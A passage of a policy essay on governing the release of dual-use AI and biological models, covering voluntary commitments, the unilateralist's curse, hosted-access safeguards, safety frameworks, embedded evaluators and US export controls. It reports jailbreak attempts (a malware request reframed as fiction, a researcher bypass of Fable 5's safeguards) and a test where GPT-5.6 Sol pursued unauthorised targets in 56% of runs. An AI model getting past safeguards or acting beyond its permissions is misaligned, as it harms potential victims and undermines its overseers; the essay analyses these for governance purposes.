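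The statement contains ten voluntary commitments. The most important for releases is to look for and reduce serious risks in protein-design software. The statement suggests doing this before release, and limiting the release of any system whose risks the developers cannot resolve. Signatories also promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to report worrying research. But they start from a presumption of openness, and the statement warns against overstating risks as an excuse to limit open science.

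Each signatory decides how to apply the commitments. The statement sets up no inspector or penalty, and the field does not vote on particular models. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories. Two people from the company were on the list a year later.

Signatories and other experts have since tried to put the promises into practice. Rosetta Commons (2025), a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop protein-design software, describes a January 2025 workshop held for this purpose. The workshop's report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommended better DNA screening, an assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular meetings between scientists and policymakers.

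Progress on testing has been slow. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) looked for developers who had assessed their own biological models and described four cases, each with different methods. They knew of no developer that had decided in advance which test result would require a precaution. One of the four, the company EvolutionaryScale, kept its full ESM3 model private and published a version trained without virus data, much as the commitments suggest. The Arc Institute had also removed dangerous viruses from the training data of its first Evo model, but it announced the model shortly before the statement appeared, so the commitments could not have prompted the removal.

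Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 2.5% of them, about 30, had a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those were leading general-purpose language models. That leaves about a dozen specialised biological models. Assessment has not become normal in the field, but these figures don't show that signatories broke their promises, because the database also includes models from non-signatories and many of the models in it pose little danger.

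Disagreement among researchers is one obstacle to community decision-making. Curtis and colleagues asked members of the Rosetta community whether safety sometimes justifies limiting access to protein-design tools, and the 54 answers varied widely. Most respondents to a related question did not find developers' reasons for past restrictions credible. The survey was small, and about three quarters of the responses came from one conference, but it suggests that a vote in this field could easily go against restricting access.

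The field has also used its influence to make a developer more open. When Google DeepMind described its AlphaFold 3 model in *Nature* without publishing the code or weights, scientists wrote an open letter about transparency, and a DeepMind employee then announced that the company would release the weights within six months. Scientists had good reasons to want the weights, since they could not check the results without them. Still, a developer that expects this reaction has less reason to hold back a model that really is dangerous.

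Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and biosecurity* that voluntary commitments are important but "cannot stand alone". Some people in the field agree when it comes to DNA. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls for universal screening and logging of synthetic DNA, and the signatories of GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* want the US Congress to make screening compulsory, which would also cover suppliers and customers who have made no voluntary commitment.

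### A website's users: GPT-4chan and Hugging Face

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an EleutherAI model on posts from a notoriously racist section of the message board 4chan. He let it post thousands of messages there without telling readers that a machine wrote them, and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

Users of the site argued about the model on the model's page. Hugging Face's staff at first left the weights available but switched off the tool that let visitors try the model in a browser. Within days they blocked downloads as well. More than 1,000 people had already downloaded the model, and copies continued to circulate through file-sharing networks. Several hundred AI researchers signed a statement, which had no legal force, condemning what Kilcher had done with the model.

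Users could give their views but not vote, and the company made both decisions. The site still works this way. Its content policy bans material such as malicious software and harassment. Anyone can report a model, and staff can then ask the uploader to change it, restrict access or remove it. Uploaders can also require people to request access before downloading.

These rules allow a lot, including the thousands of models with their refusals removed, which many users want for harmless reasons such as writing violent fiction. Hugging Face can act much faster than a court, but it normally does so only after a model is published.

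### The public who bear the risk

An engineered pandemic could harm anyone, including people who have never used AI. They can't all meet, so organisers choose a sample. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online Community Forum. They read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after, to measure how discussion changed their opinions.

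The forum showed that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in some depth, but Meta chose the subject, which was how chatbots should advise and interact with people. Participants did not decide whether Meta should publish the weights of its next Llama model, and Meta did not have to follow their advice. The sample left out most of the world, where people would face the same risks from a published model.

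A smaller group can have more control over something it owns. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations for people with dwarfism or impaired vision, each of which was preparing 400 photographs for training AI. The organisations wrote their own licence terms to prevent disrespectful uses, and a project leader at each made the final decisions about its dataset. They remained worried about enforcement. Each organisation could at least refuse to share its photographs, whereas people at risk from a pathogen do not hold the model weights that might help someone make it.

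### A shared review board

Stanford researchers proposed a more formal arrangement in 2022. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, wanted a board with members from universities, industry and civil society to review researchers' requests for access to large models. It would work as follows:

1. A developer describes the available models and the research it most wants to see.
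2. A researcher submits a short proposal that explains the purpose, the type of access needed and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members review it, including the developer.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or delay, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher access.

The board would publicly disclose any decision that went against its recommendation. Liang and colleagues hoped norms would emerge from many individual cases, because it is easier to judge one researcher's request than to write a general rule. They also thought a board dominated by developers would not deserve public trust, but one without them might achieve little.

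The proposal suits hosted models, where a developer can end a researcher's access. It is riskier if the researcher receives the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. Review also helps only if developers take part. CFG complains that each developer still decides alone whether to publish weights, with no shared standards.

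### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published. All of them want to do the right thing, and each runs its own tests. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

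The developer that publishes will be the one that most underestimated the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less, as Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

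If each of N developers has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 50 developers and the same 5% error rate, it rises to 92%. Better tests help, but even if each of 20 developers errs only 1% of the time, the chance of a release is still 18%.

The curse is worst for models that are only moderately harmful, because those are easier to misjudge. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve. Take the typical size of that error (one standard deviation) as the unit. If the true harm is one unit, the chance that someone acts reaches about 50% with only four people. With 20 people, the same model gives these results:

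| True harm of publishing | Chance that one developer misjudges it | Chance that at least one of 20 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16% | 97% |
| 2 units | 2.3% | 37% |
| 3 units | 0.1% | 3% |

These calculations assume good intentions, but real developers gain users and reputation from publishing, which probably makes them more optimistic. On the other hand, few organisations can train a leading language model, so few people could release one. Many more could release a specialised biological tool, which a university team can often build cheaply. Any employee with access to a model's files could also release it.

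### What votes and vetoes would change

The 20 developers could agree to follow a majority vote. At least 11 would then have to make the same mistake before anyone published the dangerous model. Or they could give each developer a veto, so that publication would require all 20 to agree. To compare the rules, suppose each developer also has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous.

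| Rule | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 64% | Almost zero |
| Majority must agree | About 1 in 2 billion | About 1 in 90 million |
| Everyone has a veto | Almost zero | 64% |

The veto lets the most pessimistic developer decide for everyone, so the group would lose many useful models. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. When a release could cause a pandemic, a group might reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals, but it could get much the same protection by requiring, say, 15 votes out of 20.

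Majority voting works this well only if developers make errors independently, but they often use the same tests, read the same papers and hire people with similar training. In the extreme case, all 20 rely on one test that has a 5% chance of missing the danger, so they all reach the same conclusion and the chance of a dangerous release is 5% under every rule. Shared errors make a dangerous unilateral release less likely, because there are fewer separate chances for someone to err, but they also remove most of the benefit of voting.

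A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared test misleads everyone, and that each developer's separate mistakes bring their total error rate to 5%. The chance of a dangerous release is then about 22% if anyone may publish and about 4% under majority rule. Voting still helps a lot, but adding more voters who trust the same test would hardly reduce the remaining 4%. A second test, designed by people who distrust the first, would reduce it more.

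A community that votes on releases also has to decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues considered including only those able to take the action, since they are fairly easy to identify. For AI, this would exclude the people at risk, as well as organisations that never built a type of model because they thought it too dangerous, leaving the more optimistic ones to vote. Letting a developer vote when it intends to publish whatever the result also seems unfair to those who have agreed to be bound by it.

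### Restraint without a vote

A developer that cannot organise a vote can still allow for the curse. Before publishing, it can ask whether it would still think the release safe if it learned that the other 19 had decided against it. Under simple assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each person should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a unit when two people are able to act, and a full unit when four are. They also suggest that people imagine how a majority would vote and act accordingly, even if they privately disagree.

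*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group whose members can act alone, and that members who understand their situation and correct for it can avoid much of the damage. This is encouraging for a few careful laboratories that know of one another, but less helpful when a developer does not know how many others have a similar model, or when one of those others has never considered the problem.

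There is also a case for acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people often cite the curse to stop others from acting, and disputes the assumption that acting alone usually does harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if the officials would not.

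For a dangerous model, the objection is a good reason to protect an employee who reveals that a company hid bad test results, but a much weaker reason to excuse one who publishes the weights. Revealing the results gives the public information it can use to demand changes, while publishing the weights also gives attackers the model.

### Secrets, departures, takeovers and delay

People cannot vote sensibly on a danger they know nothing about, but explaining the danger may spread it. If a charity tells 500 members that its model can redesign a particular virus, it has also told them what to try. The protein designers' statement addresses this risk by calling for secure meetings and for tests that do not create "roadmaps for misuse". A charity could show the details to a few specialists and give other members only a summary. Those members would then depend on the specialists' judgement, so the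 arrangement would be closer to a review board than to community rule.

A vote also binds only those who choose to respect it. In free software, anyone who dislikes a project's decisions can copy the code and start a rival version, called a fork. This usually keeps leaders accountable, because contributors can leave. With a dangerous model, the same freedom lets one contributor who has the weights publish them after losing a vote 499 to 1. The community could sue or expel that person, but neither would recover the copies. A project that wants its votes to count must therefore keep the weights with a few trusted people, which gives them more power than the other members.

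Groups can also be taken over, which is why the Free Software Foundation has no general membership vote. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, its directors wrote that control by members would have left it "vulnerable to being taken over by people who disagreed with its mission". They feared that open source supporters who did not share its principles would join and vote to change them, and that companies could pay thousands of people to sign up. Instead, the foundation's voting members are its current directors and some former ones, and the governing body appoints its own new members.

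An AI project with open membership would have the same weakness. A company that wanted a free copy of a powerful model could encourage its staff to join before the vote, and enthusiasts who oppose all restrictions could join too. A waiting period before new members can vote would make this harder. A self-appointing board avoids the problem, but members cannot remove it if it makes a bad decision. The foundation argues that when society needs to prohibit some use of computers, legislatures should do it democratically, and it does not think private groups should settle every question of harm.

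Finally, discussion takes time. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they held the pause until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the following February. That was quick for a new field, but a similar delay in AI could use up the four to seven months by which downloadable models trail the best hosted ones in cyber ability. The delay does little harm if everyone waits, as the microbiologists did, but the discussion protects nobody if one developer publishes before it ends.

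### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

The closest precedent in biology began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads among people. Supporters thought the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Critics feared the papers would teach someone how to start a pandemic.

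Fouchier described the work at a conference in September 2011, before any outside body had considered whether it should be published. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish them without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals waited. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days and lasted about a year.

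The compromise failed because health officials and vaccine researchers would still have needed the missing details, and nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to them. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions, which made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

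The outcome for Fouchier's paper depended on the voting rule. The authors could have published everything in 2011 if they had acted alone, and the board would not have approved the full paper if each member had held a veto. The choice of experts also mattered. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication, complained that the evidence presented at the March meeting favoured it.

The journals could hold back the papers because few people had them and the authors cooperated. A developer with unpublished weights is in a similar position, although a leak could be worse because anyone with the weights can start using the model at once, whereas a reader of the flu papers still needed a laboratory and considerable skill. The developer can also offer vaccine laboratories hosted access, an option the flu researchers lacked, but it has to build that service and decide who qualifies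 before the argument about publication starts. Nobody had done the equivalent work in 2012, and the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding details that health officials needed.

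## Company control: hosted access, staged release and self-imposed rules

Most organisations that sell hosted access are companies, but companies such as Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot also publish weights. OpenAI has done both, publishing gpt-oss but keeping the weights of GPT-6 Astra. Once a company publishes a model, it has no more control over it than any other publisher would, so its extra control comes from keeping the weights and paying people to monitor how customers use the model.

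### From a suspicious request to a closed account

Suppose a man pays for a hosted model and asks it to write a program that will spread through a hospital's network and lock its files. The provider has several chances to stop him:

1. The model refuses, because its developer trained it to. The man rewrites his request as a scene in a thriller.
2. A classifier, which is a program that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse, recognises the new version and blocks the answer.
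3. He keeps trying, so the provider marks his account as high-risk. The model now refuses questions that it would answer for other customers.
4. An investigator reads his stored conversations and finds that he obtained several harmless-looking parts of the program earlier in the week.
5. The provider closes the account, looks for others with the same payment card and warns the hospital.
6. Engineers add his wording to their tests, so that it stops working for everyone.

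The man is hypothetical, but OpenAI describes similar layers of safeguards for Astra, including stricter limits for high-risk accounts and repeated checks that old jailbreaks still fail. When testers tried to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a host must monitor accounts as well as single requests. Each failed attempt also gives the host another chance to detect the user.

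Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. It is preparing a system to monitor conversations stored on business customers' own computers. Until that system is ready, some customers can use the model without any data retention, so investigators would be unable to read their past conversations.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its classifier flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Closing every flagged account would punish about ten innocent customers for each attacker, so the provider needs a milder first response. Anthropic usually sends flagged questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity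 and Opus 5 for biology. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted, including work by defenders.

The man could also return under a false name or use someone else's account. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) and used up a substantial amount of its credit. An API key identifies a paying customer's software, so a provider could easily mistake the attackers' requests for METR's own research. But a stolen key stops working as soon as someone cancels it.

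A host can also withdraw a whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. Only a limited group inside OpenAI was using it. The company suspended their access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5 unavailable to all its customers after a US government directive, and later restored it. Anthropic has since changed the model's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

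### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Astra

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published a model of the same size.

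GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and many researchers thought the caution was excessive, but the delay did give people time to study the smaller versions. If the May version had proved harmful, OpenAI could have cancelled the later releases, but it could not have recalled weights it had already published. A company that stages hosted access can restrict that access again.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. On 9 June it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 drops some of those safeguards for a small group of partners.

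The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work the same way. Security teams and life scientists can apply to separate verification programmes. The safeguards seem to affect other users little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. But a student who asks Fable about a virus may get an answer from a weaker model. The safety of the two tiers also depends on Anthropic's judgement about whom to approve.

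OpenAI released Astra 27 days after publicly warning about it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and said the safeguards were good enough for release, which followed two days later. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced security functions from the first testers to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

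OpenAI had to guard against both malicious customers and the model itself acting without permission. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that surrounded an extremely difficult task with tempting targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong, and a model may fail differently next time. OpenAI therefore also runs monitors that can pause or stop a suspicious task.

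### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules about which precautions a test result requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a 29-page document, as SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026. Such a framework usually works as follows:

1. The company describes a dangerous level of ability in advance.
2. It tests each new model for that ability.
3. If the model reaches the level, or the company cannot rule that out, the model needs stronger safeguards.
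4. Executives decide whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to release the model.

The voluntary *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set limits on acceptable risk, check them before each major decision to proceed, and consider staged release.

The company has a lot of discretion at every step. Suppose its rule requires strong safeguards for any model that can complete at least five of ten expert hacking tasks. A new model completes four with ordinary software tools and six with better ones. Someone at the company has to decide which result counts, and their colleagues may have spent months preparing the launch.

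Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

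METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the risk was low, Anthropic's favourable reading of a borderline result probably did little harm. A company could read a borderline result on pathogens just as favourably, and the public would learn of it only if an outsider had seen the private figures.

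The company can also change the rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for this is that one company's restraint achieves less once a similar model is available. But several companies with the same clause could lower their standards one after another. OpenAI was also setting the standard for Critical models while deciding whether Astra met it.

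If a company publishes a model's weights, its framework should count only the safeguards that still work after users modify the model. A model may therefore be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish, even if its test scores are the same in both cases.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

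In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent researchers employee-level access, and in October the company gave it to six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements vary.

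| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to agreed questions | A few models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of a public report | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
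| What the evaluator can still do | Say whether it thinks the redactions are justified | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Give the full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

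Even so, these terms are better than the earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing.

Most of this work concerns models that act against their developers' wishes. It does not directly test whether a customer could get help with a pathogen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, among its evaluators. For a dual-use model, SecureBio's access may matter more than METR's.

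### What outsiders can check

A company has good reasons to keep some evidence secret, because a full account of a dangerous ability could help attackers, and training details could help competitors. But secrecy makes it hard to tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful.

METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

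Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the need to keep information out of print did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a private copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, unless Anthropic has reason to think the committee would leak the report.

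Some critics think embedded evaluators are no real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses these ties. But it has also published a conclusion that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing.

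The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic had already shown that outside testing depends on its consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The evaluators can still embarrass a company that ignores them, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if it has little influence on actual decisions.

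### Commercial pressure

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that in less than three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-level model to selling a public version. This timing could mean either that its engineers built much better safeguards or that customer demand made the company less cautious.

Commercial pressure can also help, because a company that is not allowed to sell a dangerous model without safeguards has a strong reason to build them. Anthropic can earn money from Fable only while the safeguards are good enough to justify a public release. A developer that gives weights away has no such incentive to improve classifiers that users would never run. But the incentive works only if the company would withhold the model when the safeguards failed, and the company itself decides whether they have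 failed.

### Theft

If someone steals a model's weights, the company loses all control over that copy. Theft is worse than publication in one respect, because the public may not know that the stolen copy exists, which would leave defenders without warning. The risk of theft is still a poor argument for publishing the model, since publication is certain to give it to every attacker, but it is a good argument for spending more on security before training.

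Outside evaluators give attackers another target. In May 2026 intruders probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but only through an API. If thieves had stolen the API key, OpenAI could have cancelled it, but it could not have recovered stolen weights. Companies should therefore keep dangerous models on their own computers and let evaluators use them there wherever the test allows it.

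### Power over customers and rivals

A company that hosts its models can cut off competitors as well as terrorists. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Nobody suggested that Windsurf was dangerous, and a company may choose its customers. But Windsurf had built a product on the models and had to find another supplier quickly.

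Restricted tiers make this power more important. If only approved security firms can use Mythos, a firm that Anthropic rejects may fall behind its competitors. A small charity without a compliance department may also find it harder than a large bank to prove that it is trustworthy. Anthropic needs some freedom to refuse suspicious applicants without telling them exactly why. It could still publish its general criteria, separate decisions about safety from decisions about competition, and let someone outside the company review a refusal.

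## State control: licensing, export rules and their limits

A state can impose one rule on every developer in its territory, including those who would never sign a voluntary commitment, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety rules and its rivals need not follow them. A state can also demand documents, compel tests, and fine or imprison people who disobey. The threat of prison may even stop a contributor who loses a vote 499 to 1 from publishing the weights anyway.

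A single national decision also weakens the unilateralist's curse. If the 20 developers in the earlier example all needed approval from one regulator with the same 5% error rate, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 64% to 5%. But the regulator has authority only in its own country. Suppose six countries each have such a regulator and a developer with a similar model. If the regulators err independently, the chance that at least one approves publication is about 26%. Once one does, people in all six countries can download the model.

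### American policy before June 2026

In 2024 NTIA compared three policies on the weights of dual-use models: restricting their publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* acknowledged that restrictions might keep dangerous biological models from people who would misuse them, but could also slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad. US restrictions would not remove the danger if other countries allowed publication.

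NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. It proposed no immediate limits on model weights and kept open the option of restricting them later. Monitoring was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it works only if officials notice a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that required a licence to send the most advanced model weights abroad. The rule covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It had already revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required some developers to report their safety tests to the government.

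President Trump partly returned to early review on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also applies only to hacking abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered.

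### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train one.

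The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, this technique added almost no risk. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it says researchers at CAISI also thought Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

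On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also obstructed harmless programming more often. The company had also promised government testers earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power. OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

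The order invited companies to cooperate, and the directive showed them what might happen if officials were dissatisfied. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. But the directive worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. If the company had published Fable's weights at the launch on 9 June, others could have copied them before the directive arrived three days later.

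### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thought there was a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knew of no precedent for using this power against every foreigner in the world.

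The harder question is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. Consider three ways in which a model can reach someone abroad:

- **An engineer emails unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory.** The laboratory receives the technology itself, so this is the clearest case of an export. The department would still need a rule that covers those weights.
- **A customer in Canada puts a question to a hosted model.** She receives an answer but never sees the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that remote use of software was not an export.
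- **A developer uploads weights for anyone to download.** The export rules generally exempt software that is freely available to the public.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether hosted access could be controlled because foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay calls this argument weak because the rules do not treat potential access to technology alone as a release. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide.

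Under the exemption for published software, a developer that hosts a dangerous model may need a licence, while one that gives the weights to everyone may not. According to Tech Policy Press, governments exempted published weights because the weights cannot be contained once they have spread. That is a good reason not to chase copies, but it does not explain why a developer should be free to publish without a test.

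The voluntary framework has the same gap. Officials completed it in early August but did not publish it, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that it left out open-weight models. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials had told AI companies they were considering adding these models. But a voluntary scheme would be unlikely to work on Chinese developers, according to a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know.

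### Where export controls can still work

The lawyer Joe Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but he argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many people need to take but only a few suppliers control. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, holds that such controls work only where the chokepoint is physical, because officials can count machines but not copies of a file.

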